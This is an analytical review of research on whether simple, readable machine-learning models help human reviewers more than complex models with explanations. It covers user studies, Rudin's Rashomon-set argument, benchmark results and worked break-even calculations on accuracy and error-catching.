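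For each dataset, 168 people took part online. Participants who saw the school models worked in primary or secondary education, and those who saw the housing models worked in property rental and leasing. Each person saw one simple model and one complex one. The simple model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear formula. The complex model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, shown with or without SHAP values. For each model, participants predicted its output for one pupil or house, named the feature most important to the model overall, and rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

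Participants were not significantly better at either task with the simple models, and they rated the simple models as more confusing in both datasets. For housing, they also felt they understood the simple models significantly less well (p = 0.014). Bell and colleagues report this statistic but say that perceived understanding did not differ.

These results surprised the researchers, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that people understood the models equally well. Each person made one prediction per model. Judging by the published test statistics, only about 33 of the 160 people compared in each dataset got one prediction right and the other wrong, and they split 20 to 13. A test that depends on so few people could easily miss a real difference.

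Combining the two simple models also hides how different they were. With the housing data, people predicted the decision tree's output significantly better than the linear formula's, and significantly better than the complex model's without SHAP. They did best of all on the complex model with SHAP, though not significantly better than on the tree. The ratings vary just as much. Counts for the school data give the share of people who found each model confusing, meaning that they scored it 4 or more out of 5:

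| School model | People who rated it | Found it confusing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 77 | 53% |
| Complex model with SHAP | 91 | 38% |
| Decision tree | 83 | 27% |
| Complex model without SHAP | 69 | 20% |

Most of the confusion about simple models of pupils' results was therefore about the formula. People found the complex model without SHAP least confusing, which makes sense because it gave them the least to read. Everyone still saw a description of the model's purpose and a guide to which features mattered most overall, which may have been enough for a rough guess at the output.

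Bell and colleagues admit a flaw in the task that asked people to name the model's most important feature overall. The screen showed a particular pupil or house, and some people instead named the feature that mattered most for that case, so the scores probably understate what they knew. This may have affected SHAP users less, because the top feature for a single case was almost always the top feature overall.

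The decision tree had the lowest scores on this task. Many people picked the feature at the top of the diagram, or one at the end of a branch, even though the instructions told them which features mattered most. The mistake is understandable, since the top of a tree looks like the most important place, but it means that people can read a short tree easily and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

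#### How much accuracy the complex models added

Bell and colleagues trained three complex and four simple models on each dataset. They compared the models' accuracy (the share of all predictions that were right) and their precision in the top quarter (the share of correct flags when a model flagged the 25% of cases with the highest scores). Precision matters more when a school or tax office can act on only a quarter of its cases.

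| Measure | Best complex model | Best simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Schools, overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Schools, precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Housing, overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Housing, precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The paper reports that both gaps in overall accuracy are under 0.01 before rounding. The one large difference is in precision on the housing task. Of 100 houses flagged by the complex model, 85 would be worth at least $645,000, compared with 78 of 100 flagged by the simple one.

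The 0.85 is the score for XGBoost, another kind of tree ensemble, which participants never saw. The random forest they did see scored 0.78, the same as the decision tree. On the school data, the random forest and the linear formula both scored 0.70. The researchers therefore did not test whether people understood the most accurate model, though they write that complex models may be both the most accurate and the easiest to understand.

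The 0.85 figure may also be wrong. In the full results, XGBoost and the random forest each found 77% of all the expensive houses in their top quarter. If two models flag the same number of houses and find the same number of expensive ones, their flags must be right equally often. Tied scores or differences in the calculation might explain the discrepancy. On the share of expensive houses found, the best complex model led the best simple one by only three points, 77% to 74%. Wider benchmarks are a better guide to how much accuracy simple models usually lose.

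### Which rules take longest to read

Models can be simple in several ways, and some of these save the reader more time than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the rules that participants had to read. The rules determined which meals or medicines would suit invented aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check whether a given recommendation fitted them, and work out whether changing one fact would change the answer.

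New concepts slowed people most. For example, a fraud model might define a "risky delivery" as one going to a new address or a parcel locker, then use that term in later rules. Each extra concept added about six seconds, while each extra line of rules added about one. Repeating the same condition in several lines made no significant difference.

People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time instead of giving it a name. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that named concepts may make the rules harder to scan because the reader has to look in two places.

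Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed. In pilot tests with time limits, accuracy fell sharply. The researchers also kept only the 367 of 900 recruits who passed a set of practice questions, so the people in the final analysis were better than average at reading rules. The fraud analysts in the Feedzai experiments spent about 40 seconds reading each payment, so an extra 20 seconds on the rules would slow them considerably.

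Verifying a recommendation usually took 10 to 16 seconds longer than predicting one, perhaps because people worked out the answer first and then compared it with the recommendation. But "verifying" only meant checking that the recommendation followed from the rules, which a validator seldom needs to do because a computer applies its own rules correctly. A validator needs to catch cases where the rules give a wrong answer, and experiments with invented aliens can't test whether people would notice this.

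In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about how plausible different rules were. People did not prefer shorter rules overall, and in two of the four subject areas they slightly preferred longer ones. A rule with more conditions may sound better informed, which could make people more willing to use a model. But it wouldn't help a validator, who has to reject plausible answers when they are wrong.

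### Whether knowing the subject matters more

A reviewer's knowledge of the subject may matter more than the model's complexity. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce and fir were the main trees in an area of forest. In a pilot, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

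For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final prediction. A control group saw the model's predictions without explanations. The others also saw how important each feature was, how much each feature contributed to the prediction, the most similar past cases, or the changes that would have reversed the prediction.

Wang and Yin (2022), in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, extended this work to three experiments and added a more complex model. They judged explanations by whether they helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it when they should. Many explanations did none of these on the unfamiliar task. Feature contributions met more of the criteria than the other explanations on the familiar task, even when the model was complex.

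This is consistent with the theory that people need their own knowledge to use an explanation. It is also evidence against the idea that an explanation computed after the fact is useful only if the model is simple. But the participants only felt they knew something about reoffending, which is far from having the experience of a judge or probation officer. Meeting more criteria also doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors.

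### Predicting the model is a different skill

Most of the evidence that people understand simple models better comes from forward simulation tasks, in which people predict the model's output. Bell and colleagues used forward simulation for one of their two main tasks, and Lage and colleagues used it alongside two related tasks. A validator doesn't need to predict the model's output, because it is already on the screen.

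*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether forward simulation predicts how people do on the real decision. For that decision, people judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

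In the first experiment, 183 people saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the second, 102 other people made the decision themselves with the AI's answer on the screen, and 65 of them also saw both kinds of explanation.

| Real decision | With similar plates | With ingredient list |
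|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | 63% | 48% |

People caught significantly more of the AI's errors when it showed similar plates than when it listed ingredients, a difference the forward simulation scores had not indicated. Their preferences were also misleading. On the real decision, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, whereas on the forward simulation task, 62% had preferred the one that showed similar plates.

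Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the difference. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can accept the answer without reading the explanation. In a small follow-up that supports this, 11 people made the real decision while thinking aloud, and most preferred the similar plates, as people had on the forward simulation task. Talking about the explanations seems to have made the participants pay attention to them. Studies that ask professionals to think aloud, such as the one on sepsis treatment, may therefore make explanations look more useful than they are on an ordinary shift.

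On its own, this is a narrow basis for rejecting forward simulation. The study compared two styles of explanation, not simple and complex models. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the styles in either experiment, so the mismatch appears only when the AI was wrong:

similar plates: 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.74

ingredient list: 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.73

The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But the apartment experiments provide stronger evidence for the objection, because the same people predicted the model's output and then made their own estimates. Those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. They were no better at using its ordinary predictions, and seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes.

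#### Adding up the bars

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) still defend forward simulation in *CoAX*. They argue that people must understand an AI's predictions before they can work with it effectively, so it is reasonable to test understanding first. They also say that earlier explanations for poor results, including the "confusion" reported by Bell and colleagues, are mostly conjecture, so they asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting how an AI would classify cases described by five facts each, such as wines of high or low quality.

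All the students who saw feature attributions ended up comparing the bars pointing towards each answer and choosing the side with the greater total, often by looking only at the longest bars. Because such attributions add up to the model's output, this method works even for someone who doesn't know what the features mean.

A high forward simulation score with SHAP may therefore show only that people can add up the values they are given. This could explain why Bell and colleagues' participants predicted the complex housing model so well when they had SHAP values. If so, the comparison with simple models is hardly fair, because people given a formula have to do the multiplication themselves, while people given SHAP values already have the products.

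Students who saw how important each feature was, but not its direction, had more trouble. Some looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the facts, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues call a flawed strategy. Others became confused and stopped using the explanation. Designers can learn from these observations how people misread an explanation, but not whether someone who reads it correctly will notice a bad wine that the AI has called good.

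### What carries over to each job

The objection doesn't undermine the apartment results on validating, because participants had to estimate real prices and correct real mistakes. The results don't support the claim that a readable model makes errors easier to catch, and they show that a visible formula can make large errors harder to notice, at least for lay people who haven't first looked at the case. An estate agent would surely be quicker to notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. The mistakes were also all of one kind, so a formula might still help when the error is in the weights, such as a weight that lowers the price of a larger apartment.

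Wang and Yin's finding about familiar subjects also applies, with some caution, because their participants made a decision before and after seeing the model's. The similar plates helped people catch errors in a real decision too, but that result concerns the style of explanation, not simple models. Lage and colleagues' times are still relevant because a validator who has to read the rules will take longer when they contain many new concepts, whether or not reading them helps.

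Bell and colleagues' study shows that people can find a linear formula confusing and can misread a short tree. An organisation that chooses a simple model for its reviewers' sake should therefore test whether those reviewers can read it. The study doesn't show which model would lead to better decisions, because no participant judged whether a prediction was right.

These experiments offer less direct evidence about investigating cases, because participants could not look for anything beyond the facts on the screen. Being able to predict the model may be more useful for investigating than for checking. An investigator who knows that a predicted price depends only on bathrooms and floor area also knows that the model ignores the bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the subway, and can start with those. The tree diagrams suggest that an investigator could mistake the top of the tree for the strongest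 lead and start with the wrong fact. Even simple rules may not make it easy to work out what would change a prediction, since Lage and colleagues' participants were slowest and least accurate on questions of this kind.

The apartment researchers used their own formula in much this way. They saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and made up the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. They say this would have been much harder with a hidden model. They were debugging a model rather than investigating a case, and they knew what they were looking for. Their participants could see the same formula, but took proper notice of the bathrooms only after a red warning.

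## What a simple model costs in accuracy, and when the cost is worth paying

An organisation that chooses a simple model so that its reviewers can read it may have to give up some accuracy. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument that this is rarely necessary, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, a computer scientist, wants simple models for decisions such as parole and medical treatment. She argues that complex models are often no more accurate on structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of past arrests). She also argues that explanations computed after the fact can misstate what a complex model does.

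Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules does about as well. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

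Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would count as a readable model if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret model sometimes performs no better than an open one, but it is less relevant to whether simple models are less accurate than complex ones. Her evidence from a 2018 credit-scoring contest is more relevant. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but readable models performed just as well.

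Rudin adds that readability can raise accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Interpretable results helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults helped much more than changing the algorithm. The most accurate models the team found were simple. However, reviewers usually can't change the data or retrain the model, so this benefit goes mainly to developers.

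### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's explanation for these results is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, develop the idea mathematically. They define the Rashomon set, named after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently, as all the models that satisfy

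error of the model ≤ error of the best model + *θ*

Here *θ* is the extra error on the training data that the analyst will tolerate. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the models under consideration that belong to this set. If the ratio is large, many models are good, and one of them may be simple.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 possible models are good. If the simple models were a random sample of the 100,000, a sample of 526 would almost certainly include a good one. If only 0.1% were good, it would take 5,156. Semenova and colleagues admit that this is artificial, because nobody picks simple models at random. They also give more realistic conditions, mainly that every complex model has a simple model close to it, but this nearly amounts to assuming the conclusion that a good simple model exists.

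Analysts can judge only indirectly whether a simple model will be nearly as accurate as a complex one on new cases. They can run several standard algorithms and compare the results. If very different algorithms score about the same, there are probably many good models, and a simple one is worth searching for.

Noise helps explain why this happens so often. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that, because of how people train models, noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios, meaning that a larger share of the models of a given type are close to the best. When outcomes depend partly on chance, a complex model can easily fit accidents in the training data, so analysts choose a simpler type of model, which has a larger Rashomon ratio. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) shows that the argument fails when outcomes follow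 a complicated rule without noise. The argument is therefore more relevant to predicting loan defaults, which involve plenty of chance, than to recognizing a dog in a photograph, which involves very little.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concludes that where noise produces many good models, there is no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. This conclusion again assumes that simple functions can represent complex ones well enough, and it depends on what counts as "good". With a tolerance of four percentage points, models that are right 89% and 85% of the time can both count as good, but the second makes over a third more errors.

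The philosopher Sina Fazelpour draws a more cautious conclusion from the same idea in *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024). Fazelpour argues that there is a trade-off between accuracy and readability only if none of the accurate models is readable, so it would be a mistake to assume in advance either that there is one or that there isn't.

### What benchmarks find

A widely reported benchmark seems to favour Rudin. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that a readable model could replace a complex one without loss of accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets. The figure comes from a study by Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and the article's writers. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) also gives 70%.

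The study's published results don't support that wording. The best complex model scored higher than the best simple one on 62 of the 90 datasets, or 69%. The article may have counted small losses as no loss, or someone may have reversed the figure. The study found that the loss was small on most datasets and very large on a few. On some, the simple model scored much higher.

The researchers compared three kinds of simple model (decision trees, rule lists and linear formulas) with complex models such as random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. They limited the simple models to seven nodes, rules or coefficients. This limit is strict, and a formula with ten inputs might have closed some of the gaps. The researchers also chose the best model on each side using the same test data they used to compare the two sides, which favours the side with more candidates. The simple side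 had three candidates and the complex side had up to six, because very large trees, rule lists and formulas counted as complex.

The complex models' advantage tended to be larger when a straight line could not separate the two classes well, and smaller when more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. The second result fits the argument about noise. But the study left out boosted trees, which build many trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, and newer models pretrained on many tables. Either could widen the gap. It also left out additive models, which draw a separate curve for each input and add the results. People can read these if there are few curves, and the model that won a prize in Rudin's credit contest was one.

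In *Transparency challenges in policy evaluation with causal machine learning*, Rehill and Biddle (2023) simplified a model that estimates how much a policy helps different people, and found that this caused an "unacceptable increase in error". Their result covers only one application, but it matters to investigators choosing a remedy, because they need this kind of estimate.

The loss also depends on whether analysts train the simple model on real outcomes or train it to copy a complex model's answers. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), which judges rules for targeting customers by profit, finds that rules learned directly from the data earn more than rules that approximate a black box. But in the 90-dataset study, copying worked slightly better on average, and the advantage came from the datasets where the complex model had outperformed the simple one. The two results may be compatible.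 The best possible rule of a given length can't do worse than a copy of the same length, but common algorithms often miss the best rule, and a complex model may filter out noise that would lead them to a worse one.

#### Images and free text

This doesn't apply as easily to scans, photographs or written reports, where there is often no readable model of similar accuracy. A list of seven rules about individual pixels would be useless. INSEAD Knowledge lists image-based diagnosis and harmful-content detection among the applications where a complex model may be the only workable choice.

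Rudin is more hopeful, and describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities to name the bird. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A person can follow the last step, which makes the explanation more faithful than a heatmap. But the model is still too large to read, and a person can't follow how it works out that two throats look alike.

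### When only the top of the list counts

Even where simple and complex models have similar overall accuracy, one may be much better at picking the cases that matter most. Public agencies can often act on only a limited number of cases, perhaps 200 people or 300 buildings a month. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore argue that agencies should judge a model by its precision among the cases it ranks highest. They also doubt that analysts can easily reduce agencies' messy records to a handful of simple inputs.

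The difference can be large. Suppose a city has 10,000 buildings, 500 of them dangerous, and can inspect 300. Every building outside the model's top 300 counts as a prediction of "safe".

| | Complex model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous buildings in the top 300 | 120 | 90 |
| Precision in the top 300 | 40% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.4% | 93.8% |

The simple model is only 0.6 points less accurate, but inspectors who use it find a quarter fewer dangerous buildings. Anyone who compared only the models' accuracy would probably call them equal.

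There is little evidence that this happens in practice. Amarasinghe and colleagues call for tests of simple models against tree ensembles on real policy problems, but do not report such a loss themselves. Bell and colleagues found that complex models did better at the top of the list on only one of two tasks, and the figure for that task may be wrong. The objection is still a good reason for an agency to measure precision on its own list before it decides.

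### How many more errors reviewers would have to catch

A less accurate model could still lead to better decisions if reviewers corrected more of its errors. Suppose the complex model is right 89% of the time and the simple one 85%. With the complex model, reviewers catch 30% of the errors and wrongly override 5% of the right answers, so their joint accuracy is

0.89 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.30 = 0.8785

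If they behave the same way with the simple model, it falls to 0.8525. The four-point gap between the models has shrunk to 2.6 points, because reviewers catch some of the extra errors. To close it completely, they would have to catch

(0.8785 − 0.85 × 0.95) ÷ 0.15 = 0.473

or about 47% of the simple model's errors. The required rate depends heavily on how much accuracy the simple model gives up:

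| Simple model's accuracy | Catch rate needed to match the complex model |
|---|---|
| 89% | 30% |
| 88% | 35% |
| 87% | 40% |
| 85% | 47% |
| 81% | 57% |

Reviewers could also make up the difference by overriding fewer correct answers. If they still caught 30% of errors, they would have to reduce the share of correct answers they override from 5% to about 2%.

The task is harder if the simple model makes all the complex model's errors as well as its own. The two models would share 110 errors out of 1,000 cases, and the simple model would make 40 more. If reviewers still caught 33 of the shared errors, they would have to catch 38 of the other 40. That might be possible if the simple model didn't account for an obvious fact in the file, such as a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. It would be very difficult if the complex model had found a subtle pattern that people can't see either.

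The experiments on simple models don't show a rise from 30% to 47%. People became worse at correcting a two-input formula's large mistakes when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed them the formula. In Bell and colleagues' study, nobody had to judge whether a prediction was right.

Other experiments produced changes of roughly this size by changing the explanation while keeping the same model. Heatmaps raised the factory workers' catch rate by about 10 points, and people judging plates of food had a catch rate 15 points higher when they were shown similar plates instead of ingredient lists. An organisation may therefore be able to help reviewers catch more errors without giving up any of the model's accuracy.

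These experiments were all short. Someone who uses the same short rule list every day for a year might learn where it fails, and could learn this faster than with a complex model, but nobody seems to have tested this. An organisation that accepts a four-point loss in accuracy to help its reviewers is therefore relying on an effect that researchers have not yet observed. If the two models are equally accurate, the organisation might as well choose the simple one.

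#### Using the simple model only where it costs nothing

The loss may also be concentrated in a small share of cases. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) pairs a complex model with a short rule list and lets the user choose between them for each case. One of the paper's lists predicts whether a child will commit an offence.

| | Share of children covered | Rule right | Complex model right |
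|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Second rule | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| Third rule | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| Fourth rule | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Using the rules for every child would lower accuracy by about 1.1 points. The first rule contributes nothing to that loss, while the fourth accounts for nearly half of it. An agency could use the first rule for most children and the complex model for the rest. However, reviewers would then have a readable model only for the easy cases, when they probably need the most help with the difficult ones.

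### Whether a simple model gives investigators better leads

A simple model would have to give investigators better leads to make up for its lower accuracy. In the building example, the complex model's list contains 120 dangerous buildings and the simple model's contains 90. Suppose inspectors find the hazard in 60% of the dangerous buildings on the complex model's list, or 72 buildings. To find 72 from the simple model's list, they would have to find the hazard in 80% of its dangerous buildings. If they found more than 75% of the hazards with the complex model, they would find more than 90, which the simple model could not match even with perfect leads.

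No experiment has compared leads from simple and complex models in this way. The main argument for simple models here is that explanations of complex ones can be wrong. Rudin points out that an explanation can reproduce a model's answers almost perfectly while using different facts. For example, a model might predict arrests from age and criminal history without using race. Because these facts are correlated with race, a second model built to explain the first could use race to reproduce its predictions, wrongly suggesting that the first model labelled someone high-risk for being black. In her view, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race.

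The same thing could happen in a fraud investigation. Suppose a model flags a payment because two unrelated customers used the same device, but the explanation attributes the flag to the age of the account, since new accounts often share devices. The investigator would spend time checking when the account was opened and might never ask about the device. A validator given the same explanation might still make the right decision, because the score was correct.

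Rudin goes too far when she writes that explanations of complex models "must be wrong". She reasons that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. That applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but an attribution such as a list of SHAP values can be incomplete without being false. She objects to heatmaps because they leave too much out. In one of her examples, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the heatmap for "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog.

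Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) share the worry. Their *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* reports the criticism that LIME and SHAP only approximate a model around one case, and adds that people can manipulate explanations, for instance by changing an image too slightly for anyone to notice. Fraudsters would have an obvious reason to try this. Baer and colleagues' experiment suggests that even moderately inaccurate heatmaps can be of little use, though an investigator misled by an explanation can usually drop the bad lead after a phone call.

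A simple model avoids this problem because its reasons are its actual calculation. But it has fewer reasons, so a reviewer using a model with two inputs gets only two places to look. If two facts carry nearly the same information, the model will probably use only one, even if the other would be easier to check. And if dozens of equally accurate models rely on different facts, as in the many-good-models argument, the reasons from any one of them are only one possible account of the case, however easy they are to read.

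Investigators also need to know what a model leaves out. The COMPAS score doesn't depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Even a judge who does know can't easily tell how far to adjust the score. With a points system, the judge can at least see how risk changes with each point. In one Rudin describes, a score of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest within three years, and a score of 2 means 73%. Still, with either kind of model, a judge could learn what is missing from a short description of the inputs.

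An investigator can get cases from one model and leads from another. An agency could rank its cases with the complex model, which is more accurate, and give investigators a few readable rules learned from past outcomes. The agency would have to make clear that the rules don't explain the ranking, but the rules might still suggest what to check.

### Audit, appeal and data entry

Some of the best reasons for choosing a simple model have little to do with how well reviewers spot errors. One is that it needs less data. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in a form with 130 entries is

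1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73

If each entry on a form has a 1% chance of being wrong, a form with three entries has about a 3% chance of containing an error. Rudin cites reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have affected bail decisions. A defendant can check three facts and dispute a wrong one, but may never find a mistake among 130. This advantage comes from having few inputs, so a complex model with three inputs would have it too.

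Auditors can also read a simple model before anyone uses it. The first rule in the list for predicting children's offences shows how this might help. As published, it applies only to children who say that someone has attacked them with a weapon, yet it covers 83.7% of the children in the data. That looks like a coding or printing mistake, and anyone who reads the rule can question it. Explanations of complex models can expose some errors too. Rudin describes a neural network that relied on the word "portable", which appeared in X-ray images and indicated the type of equipment, and says that even an after-the-fact explanation would have revealed the problem.

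The law may also favour simple models. INSEAD Knowledge says they are the only option where the law requires organisations to explain their decisions, citing American rules on refusing credit and European data-protection rules. But Rudin thinks the European rules require only an explanation, and that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate. If she is right, the law gives organisations little reason to choose a simple model, which is part of her complaint.

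Some philosophers would accept less accuracy to make a decision fairer to the person it affects. Fazelpour describes a proposal to put accuracy first in medical diagnosis and interpretability first when allocating scarce resources, because people who are refused something deserve to know how the decision was made. He objects that a less accurate model doesn't always lead to less accurate decisions, because the decisions also depend on how people use the model. The break-even calculation supports him in principle, but someone still has to show that people use the simple model better.

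Rudin proposes two policies. The first would ban complex models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate simple model exists. The second would only require organisations that introduce a complex model to report how accurate simple ones are. The second seems easier to defend, because regulators would learn how much accuracy a simple model loses and could decide for themselves whether to accept that loss. Organisations should also report precision at the top of the list, or regulators could miss the kind of loss in the building example.

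Simple models also take work to build. Finding the best short rule list is a hard computational problem, and choosing meaningful inputs requires people who know the subject. Rudin argues that in high-stakes work, the harm from using a flawed model outweighs this effort. That is plausible for a court system that will use a model for years, but less so for a small charity that needs a list of households by next month.

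### How much accuracy people would give up

People say they would accept a small loss of accuracy for a rule they can read. Pan and colleagues surveyed 154 people and excluded ten who failed validation questions. For each prediction, participants saw the estimated accuracy of a readable rule and a complex model, then chose between them. About 80% were willing to use the rule if it was up to 4% less accurate in relative terms. At 5%, the share fell by roughly 20 points, but at least 30% chose the rule even when it was 25% less accurate.

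A drop from 89% to 85% is a relative loss of 4.5%, so about 60–80% of these participants would probably have accepted it. Yet reviewers would have to catch 47% of errors instead of 30% to keep that drop from making decisions worse. The participants may have valued readability for its own sake, or assumed they would notice when a readable rule was wrong.

Most of the participants were computer science and business students, with an average age of 28, and the results did not affect them. A patient or a defendant might choose differently. Pan and colleagues conclude that the person using the model should make the choice because preferences vary so much. That suits someone deciding about their own affairs, but it is harder to justify when the user is a reviewer and the extra errors harm someone else.
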